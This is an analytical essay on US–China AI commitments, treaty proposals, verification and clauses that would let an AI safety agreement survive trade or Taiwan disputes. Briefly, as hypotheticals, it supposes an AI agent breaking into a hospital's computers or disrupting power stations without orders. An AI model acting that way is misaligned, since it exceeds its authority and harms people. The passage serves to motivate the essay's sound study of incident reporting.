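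A routine is not enough to preserve an agreement, however, when one side can gain leverage by suspending it. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the two countries' shared rivers, had survived three wars and was as separate from their other disputes as the nuclear agreement. India suspended it in April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack, and said it would remain suspended until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan depends on those rivers for most of its irrigation, so India could expect the suspension to put pressure on Pakistan in a way that withholding a list of nuclear plants would not.

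## AI commitments made so far inside and outside wider deals

US and Chinese commitments to each other on AI are mostly talks and declarations. A government can suspend talks without breaking a treaty, as China did in 2022 and 2024 to protest American support for Taiwan. People outside government have proposed binding AI treaties, but the two countries have not signed one with each other.

### Earlier suspensions over Taiwan

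On 5 August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks and four kinds of cooperation on crime, drugs and illegal migration. The cancelled military talks included regular meetings on safety at sea, even though these had their own agreement, signed in 1998.

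Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. The main military talks resumed only after their next summit, in California in November 2023. China also used the suspended cooperation as leverage. At the California summit, it agreed to resume work against fentanyl, and the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensics institute, as Beijing had wanted.

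A direct line helps only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

Biden and Xi also agreed in California to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round followed under Biden.

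In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation after one round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. But two months later it gave the United States advance notice before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. In November 2024, with the talks still suspended, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts of the meeting.

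The Lima statement required no further meetings, so China had nothing to suspend afterwards, and the statement's durability therefore means rather little. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it, though both have their own obvious reasons not to let software start a nuclear war.

Trade disputes seem to have disrupted such talks less than disputes over Taiwan have. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025 to discuss safety at sea, just as Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. But they had arranged the meeting before the announcement, so this is weak evidence.

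### The September 2026 summit

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

The two governments then published almost identical sentences about AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese text, which uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in" rather than by November.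 The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording.

They settled very little, however. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, finds it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, nothing in the published sentences would oblige Washington to report it within a certain time, name the company or explain what went wrong.

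After the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The sentences that both governments published contain no such promise.

The AI terms came in a list of largely unrelated results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also mentions tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. The White House also said China had promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents also extended their trade truce by two months.

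The two governments linked some of the trade terms to one another. According to VOA, China tied larger purchases of American farm goods to the promised tariff cuts. But neither government announced that the AI terms depended on the rest of the package, so they are not embedded provisions in any legal sense, although the governments announced them as part of it. They are not separable agreements either, because they consist of a few sentences in two press releases, with no procedure for officials to follow when the leaders stop talking.

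### Chip curbs on the eve of Shenzhen

Companies need advanced chips to train and run large AI models, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a gap in these restrictions that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt.

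The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead, and the Chinese account of it didn't mention chips. According to American media, Trump had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked him about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He was timing chip policy around a summit even though no agreement required him to.

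Export controls have been part of the trade truce from the start. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China introduced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. Both governments suspended these measures under the truce. If the United States adds new chip rules, China can respond by restoring its rare-earth controls, which would directly hurt American manufacturers. Leaving an AI dialogue would put much less pressure on Washington, so China has some reason to stay in it.

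### Two accounts of one meeting

Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen about AI were general. He said China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the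 two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent described a completed agreement about war, while Xi was describing what the two countries should do about AI in general. Bessent may well be right, since leaders often agree on more than their officials publish. The White House did not immediately publish its own account, so outsiders could not compare two official texts as they had in September.

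Trump's public position on rules for AI is also unclear. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. These statements are consistent if he means that the two governments would set rules for themselves without an international body to enforce them.

Even in Bessent's wording, the military promise can be interpreted broadly. If a commander sent out 200 drones and let their software choose targets for the next week, the commander's government could claim to have kept the promise because a human launched the operation. The Lima statement is narrower but clearer, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

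| Commitment | Who has stated it | State of play in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Both governments, in their accounts of the same meeting | A declaration with no means of checking |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments, in nearly the same words | The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but press accounts describe no separate session |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments, in nearly the same words | Agreed, but Bessent did not say in November whether it was working |
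| Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | No joint text |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, at a press briefing | Announced without details |

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. That would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because officials who know how the other side tests its models can ask better questions after an accident.

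### How much depends on the trade truce

The truce runs until 10 January 2027, when China's suspension of several measures against the United States is due to end, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) on the German investor site Aktiencheck. The measures include controls on rare earths, an extra 24% tariff on American goods, port fees and sanctions on American companies. None of the AI terms has an expiry date linked to the truce, so a promise to keep humans in command would still stand if the truce ended and every tariff came back.

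The dialogue and the incident channel are more exposed to a breakdown in trade talks, because they need officials to keep meeting and some of those officials also handle trade. Bessent has taken part in the trade talks with China, and Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. If the trade talks break down, the two governments may lose their regular chance to settle how the channel should work.

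Disputes over chips appear to be hurting the prospects for AI safety talks even while the truce holds. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of such talks had probably shrunk because of a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see the American cabinet fighting over chips and did not know whom it could talk to.

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding, and events over the next two weeks gave some support to his claim. On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain legged robots and their parts would need licences from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives national security and non-proliferation as the official reasons. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China curbs humanoid robot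 exports over security concerns* (2026), calls the move tit-for-tat, after American restrictions on foreign robots in July. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees it as part of a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese firms play a key role. Neither report describes any change to the AI terms.

So far, though, this has been an easy test. China would gain nothing by withholding what the military understanding requires, and renouncing it would make China look reckless. Bessent's remarks in the same interview also give reason to doubt that competition and cooperation will stay separate. He said that American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right about the attacks, they are the kind of incident that the new channel should handle. But a call about one would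 be an accusation, so China might not answer.

Judging by 2022 and 2024, Taiwan is a greater danger to the AI dialogue than tariffs. Xi said in Shenzhen that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). A large arms sale to Taiwan could stop the dialogue even if the truce survived.

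If the AI talks stop in January, it may be hard to tell whether chips, tariffs or both were the cause. The truce expires that month, and the new Congress convenes. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that they are signalling they will press for stricter controls on advanced AI chips.

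The truce also helps the AI terms by giving the two presidents a reason to keep meeting. Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper AiF. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan among the expected subjects.

But within two months Trump went from wanting to leave AI alone to promising guardrails, and trade does not obviously explain the change. KJZZ points out that he was under pressure at home over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If that pressure changed his mind, the promise may depend more on domestic politics than on the tariff deal.

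### The Council of Europe's convention

The most complete international text on AI is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which has no connection with the US–China truce. The Council, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign it that September. China took no part in drafting it.

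The convention is a stand-alone agreement. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and a party can leave with about three months' notice. Parties must make sure governments' use of AI respects human rights and offer remedies to people it harms. They have more freedom in dealing with private companies. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties, but nobody has the right to inspect its laboratories.

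For AI safety, the exclusions matter more than the exit clause. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet in use. A company could therefore develop a very dangerous model, or an army could deploy one, without being restricted by the convention.

Because the convention is a separate text, it has stayed out of disputes over tariffs and Taiwan, but this does not ensure that governments will ratify it. The United States signed it under Biden, but Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes ratification unlikely while he is in office.

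### Talks on autonomous weapons

The United States, China and Russia all take part in talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Governments began the talks in 2014 and agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

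In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it should be binding. By 2025 the group's draft combined a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully with rules on human control for all others. That September, 42 states said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

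Progress is slow because the group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. The consensus rule also lets outside disputes disrupt the talks. In March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, and delegates had to meet informally. The group resumed formal meetings later that year.

The governments with the most advanced armed forces have also defined the problem narrowly. China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has described these as weapons that work without any human intervention from start to finish and that nobody can stop once they are running. Few armies would want such a weapon. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each target. Both countries could therefore accept the promise Bessent described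 without giving up any weapon they plan to build.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a good example of separable limits. Each type of weapon has its own protocol, and a state can join or leave one while its obligations under the others stay the same. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the fighting stops. If governments added a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would stay in force even if a dispute led states to leave the landmine protocol.

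Any protocol the review conference adopted would bind only the states that accept it. Supporters who are tired of the consensus rule want to move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly. A resolution on autonomous weapons passed there in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Russia voted against it. A majority could negotiate a treaty there without Russia's consent, but it could not make Russia join.

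## What carries over to an AI safety agreement

Researchers have drafted treaties that would bind the United States and China far more tightly than their current promises on AI. Most of these cover only AI. A few commentators would rather trade AI limits for chips. This might make an agreement more attractive, but would expose it to disputes over the terms of the trade.

### What the proposals tie together

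The strictest detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The institute's researchers think that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Under their draft, governments would ban large training runs, in which computers do vast amounts of arithmetic to adjust a model's internal numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder "conditional" treaty, under which companies could keep building larger models unless auditors found the risk unacceptable.

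| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²² arithmetic operations needs approval, and training above 10²⁴ is banned | A computing threshold that national AI safety institutes set and revise |
| Duties | Move large groups of chips into monitored sites, and stop research that leads towards superintelligence | Audit models, security and management, and pause a model that the institutes judge too risky |
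| Verification | Inspectors at data centres, inspections at 24 hours' notice, whistleblowers, and each side's own intelligence | Institutes' access to the inner workings of models, records of chip sales and energy use, and inspections |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, during which the state gives up its large groups of chips | No exit clause |
| Benefits | Security, and access to AI chips for permitted uses | Trade and shared benefits, suggested as incentives |

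Neither draft depends on a wider settlement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would allow only members to own large numbers of AI chips, but that benefit of membership is part of what the treaty regulates.

Their ban would stop work that companies already do. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would permit. Other proposals are far looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them give thresholds, and their outright bans start at 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range.

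The conditional treaty has no exit clause, but its members would not be free to leave at will. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must then give 12 months' notice. The larger weakness is that each country would mostly audit its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues accept that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in their own countries. The US government might not believe a Chinese institute that cleared a Chinese model.

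The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has proposed a trade across issues. According to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, he wants the United States to scrap its chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy with China to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Negotiators would still have to agree on thresholds, inspections and exit terms. If they copied the NPT, a member could leave on three months' notice, and every member except the leading powers would face compulsory inspections. China would get chips without having to limit its own models.

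The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, opposes both a "chips for safety" deal and a grand bargain with China. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) likewise favours an agreement on superintelligence alone that lets commercial competition continue.

Some evidence supports including trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. The selection effect may explain part of this, since governments more readily accept enforcement on matters where they expect to comply.

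Chips are a poor incentive to offer for a training cap, however, because extra chips make a state better able to break the cap and increase what it could gain by doing so. Their value to China may also be falling. In January 2026 the United States stopped refusing by default to export chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 and began to judge exports case by case, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). It thus gave up part of what it could have offered, without getting any AI limit in return. Fudan University reports that Trump said in May that China had chosen not to approve purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. If he was right, China would have less reason to keep a cap it had accepted in return for American chips as its own chips improved.

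### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when no other state had atomic weapons, the United States offered to give them up. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous atomic work worldwide and license or inspect the rest. The plan covered only atomic energy and did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to settle their disputes over Poland, Germany or Iran.

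Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a dispute over which side would take the first risk. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at a later stage. Washington could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and then kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that his own government wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue. A few days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse, with all atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect.

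Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, with no great-power veto in the Security Council, but Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless to Moscow in practice, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

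A better sequence might not have saved the talks. Stalin was set on building a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Putting the plan in a separate text did not protect it from the general decline in relations. Governments later settled for the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) takes this as a sign that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly.

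An AI treaty could easily revive the dispute over whether verification or limits should come first. The United States would want to locate China's chips before American companies stopped training, because it could not otherwise tell whether Chinese companies had stopped too. China would want the leading companies to stop first. The Pentagon could also use a full list of Chinese data centres to choose bombing targets, and the Commerce Department could use it to see how many restricted chips had reached China despite export controls.

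Two ideas from the 1940s could help. An American plan of December 1945 would have let the parties start a stage before finishing the previous one, so that a single delay did not hold up the rest. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which Baruch based his plan, proposed spreading the international authority's reactors among several countries, so that no state gained too much if the arrangement collapsed. Scher and colleagues mention similar options, such as moving important data centres to third countries or installing switches that would let either power permanently disable the other's chips. Such switches would make a breakdown less dangerous for the side that had kept its promises. But a government might also use them in an unrelated dispute, and hackers would look for them.

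Their draft also includes a veto. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and an inspection of a suspected site would need its approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they cite as their model, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. With this rule, a council of two could stop an inspection only if both members agreed. The convention's rule is better, but no state requested such an inspection in its first 25 years, and no voting rule can make a government let inspectors in.

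Scher and colleagues avoid the veto on punishment by letting each member judge for itself. A state with credible evidence of a serious breach could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, and the Council would review them afterwards. Scher and colleagues think open threats deter better than vague ones. They may be right, but during a political breakdown two nuclear powers would each be interpreting weak evidence about the other while already authorised to attack.

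### Where AI differs from weapons

Governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. A treaty between states would work only if each government could control its companies. The United States has shown that it can do so quickly, if clumsily. In 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the affected models for everyone. A government can therefore keep enforcing a limit on its own companies even when its talks with other governments have stopped.

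The episode also shows how many people a limit on AI can affect. Few businesses suffer when a government scraps missiles, but many now depend on AI, and they will press to loosen an agreement whenever it looks unstable. But civilian use also gives negotiators something to offer members within the treaty's own subject, such as computing for medical research.

Verification is both easier and harder than it was for missiles. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors can try to count the chips as they leave the factory. But satellite images cannot show whether the computers in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current export controls provide no way to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, to detect diversion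 through third countries, or to stop a restricted company from renting computing power. Chips that report their own location and workload could one day allow verification to continue without foreign inspectors. Until that technology matures, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with physical access, the kind of checking that Russia could stop at once under New START.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that makes an AI limit harder to keep. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which further progress stops being useful, so the temptation to cheat may keep growing.

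On the other hand, few states are near the front of AI development. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) counts about two dozen leading laboratories, all in the United States or China. Those two governments could bring an agreement into force without waiting for the 30 ratifications that the adapted CFE Treaty needed. They would soon need other states to join, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

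They would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. This is sensible in principle, but China has suspended talks over Taiwan more often than over any other dispute. An agreement that starts counting chips at Taiwanese factories could not be completely separate from that dispute, whatever its text said.

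### What a two-year stall would mean

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that on METR's measure the length of tasks that systems complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. In June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

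If the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year stall, a 64-fold increase. A system that could manage one day's work at the start could manage 64 working days, or about three months' work, by the end.

The rate at which AI systems are improving is uncertain, and small differences in it compound over two years. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimates that the length of tasks systems complete half the time has doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, a task length of one day would grow to about 294 days in two years, compared with about 13 days at the slower rate. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best systems had reached by spring 2026. Its tasks mostly involve software, so a system that can do three months of programming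 could still fail at many other jobs.

These figures apply when companies continue at full speed because governments have not yet agreed on a limit. A delay is less dangerous once a cap is in force, but the cap weakens if nobody revises it. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a company could use the permitted 10²⁴ operations to build a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start.

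Small, hidden groups of chips would also become more useful. The draft allows groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their maximum speed, would need about four years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of improvements in methods, they could train an equally capable model in a little over five months. The proposed ban on research is meant to prevent these improvements, but it would be the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

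The draft lets its technical director tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. During a stall, the limit would therefore return to its outdated level. Negotiators could reverse this default by having the threshold fall on an agreed schedule unless both governments voted to stop it. The fallback limits at Dayton similarly left nobody much to gain from blocking the talks. A government might still leave the treaty if progress slowed and the automatic cuts began to look pointless.

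### Three kinds of commitment

An *incident channel* has the strongest case for a stand-alone agreement. Suppose an American company's AI agent starts disrupting Chinese power stations without orders from anyone. Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was under attack, and Washington would badly want its explanation to be believed. Neither side gains much by breaking a promise to explain such events, so neither needs an outside benefit to keep it. The channel also has to work when relations are at their worst, because that is when a government is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

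The channel may work better within a wider relationship, because summits and trade talks keep officials meeting, and they are more likely to answer calls from people they know. Regular use would help, as it has with the lists that India and Pakistan exchange each January. A duty to reply would help too. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a government to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Those deadlines suit a dispute over a suspicious data centre but are much too slow for a failing power grid.

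The security risk of a *testing or transparency duty* depends on who does the testing. Each government could test its own companies' most advanced models before release and share its methods and a summary of the results, which would inform both sides without revealing much. American and British institutes have gone further by jointly testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they work for allied governments. A rival's inspector who learns how a model does something dangerous may also learn how to copy it. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a basic obstacle to arms control, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal more than the other can safely show.

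The more intrusive form might therefore need an outside benefit, particularly for the country with more to hide. The 2024 talks in Geneva suggest that China would ask for one. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who hoped to get export controls lifted. But if China allowed foreign access in exchange for chips, that access would probably end with the next chip dispute. The less intrusive form could continue on its own. Governments could reduce this commitment for a while more safely than the other two, provided they kept testing at home and preserved the records for later inspection.

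A *cap on training or deployment* is the hardest to classify, because whether it needs outside benefits to hold depends on what governments believe. Suppose a government thinks that breaking a training cap would bring it a gain of 100 if all went well and a loss of 1,000 if it ended in catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, breaking the cap is worth 90 minus 100, or −10, and it will comply without outside benefits. At 5%, breaking the cap is worth 95 minus 50, or 45, so it would have to stand to lose outside benefits worth at least that much if it broke the cap. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the fear that the rival will cheat first, which makes cheating more tempting.

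Scher and colleagues rely on the first kind of belief. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade leaders to act, but they acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. Until that changes, the argument for embedding a cap is that neither country would sign a stand-alone one, because the United States would be giving up its lead and China would be giving up a chance to overtake it.

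The argument against is that the cap would depend on a relationship that could fail just when the cap was most needed. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls current relations a "tactical truce" between governments that have seen how much economic pain each can inflict. If the truce collapsed, the benefits would end and each side would have more reason to fear a secret project. Unlike North Korea's return to its guard posts, a breach of the cap could also be impossible to reverse, because no government could recover a model that a company had trained and published.

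A cap on deployment carries less risk of a sudden, hidden breach, because customers notice which models are on sale. But it applies only after a model has been trained, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every computer that can run it. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the training for this reason.

A training cap may therefore need outside benefits more than the other commitments do, and also be the commitment most harmed by losing them. The one-sided rule from the enforcement model would partly solve this problem. Breaching the cap would end the trade benefits, but the cap would stay in force if the benefits ended. However, the country supplying the benefits could then withdraw them and still hold the other to its promise, and China would be unwise to accept that from the United States, which changes its chip rules so often. China might accept the rule if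 it could respond by suspending something of similar value, such as visits by American inspectors, while the cap stayed in place.

### Clauses for a separable instrument

Negotiators who sign an AI limit alongside a trade deal can write the limit so that it could continue without the deal. Earlier agreements contain most of the clauses they would need, though each clause has failed or been used for another purpose in at least one case.

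| Clause | Precedent for it | Precedent against it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | Each protocol of the 1980 weapons convention continues if a state leaves another | The convention on Black Sea vessels had its own text and ended with the articles it accompanied |
| Its own body | Northern Ireland's disarmament commission kept working while devolved government was suspended | Russia cancelled a meeting of New START's commission, and its work largely stopped |
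| Its own budget | Egypt, Israel and the United States pay for the Sinai observers | The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011 after its members admitted Palestine |
| A review date | NPT members have met every five years and kept the treaty without amending it | Egypt used the 1995 decision on extending the NPT as leverage in the Middle East talks |
| Other disputes do not suspend it | Article VI of the Egypt–Israel treaty | India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty over terrorism |
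| Reduced duties in a stall | Russia kept announcing missile launches after it suspended New START | South Korea suspended one clause of the 2018 agreement, and the North renounced all of it |
| Graduated responses | The Chemical Weapons Convention moves from questions to sanctions | North Korea left the NPT and kept building bombs despite sanctions |

The agreement should take effect when the United States and China ratify it, whatever happens to tariffs. The body that runs it needs permanent staff who can receive data and send questions between government meetings, since a commission of only the two rivals stops working when one refuses to attend. To fund the staff, the founding countries should pay into a reserve that could cover about two years of work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Executive Council members would pay yearly contributions, which either power could withhold.

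A review date is useful only if the limits continue when the review fails. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years, which is nine doublings at the four-month rate, and admit that the interval may need to be shorter. Technical thresholds need to be reviewed more often than the treaty as a whole. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal in which members revisit the threshold every year and another in which they do so every couple of months. Specialists could do this without giving politicians a regular opportunity to renegotiate the whole treaty.

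The clause on other disputes could bar parties from suspending their duties under the agreement over trade, sanctions or territory. Export controls are harder to handle because a chip restriction can be an ordinary trade measure or a breach of a promised benefit. The agreement would have to list exactly which exports it promises, so that disputes over any other chips stay outside it. Negotiators should also keep broad political principles out of the preamble, given how Russia used "indivisible security".

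The clause on stalls should list the duties that continue during a stall, including answering the incident channel, obeying the cap, leaving registered chips where they are, and keeping records of how they were used. Foreign visits and interviews with researchers could pause. But if either government could pause them indefinitely, it could easily end inspections without leaving the agreement. A pause could therefore expire after 90 days and be renewable once. If the visits did not then resume, the other side could cut off chip supplies or other benefits, but could not exceed the cap.

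That would be one step in a graduated response. Earlier steps would be a request for an explanation and extra monitoring, and later ones would include sanctions. Governments would find such an agreement easier to sign if it did not authorise military strikes in advance, and they would still have their existing right of self-defence.

The last problem is how a state leaves the agreement. A year's notice, which the Outer Space Treaty also requires, would allow three doublings if the departing state resumed training at once. Scher and colleagues would therefore require that state to give up its large groups of chips before leaving, though they concede they found no real precedent for this. A government that has decided to race would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. A more modest rule would keep the cap and the monitoring in force throughout the notice period, which would at least give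 the other members a year to prepare.
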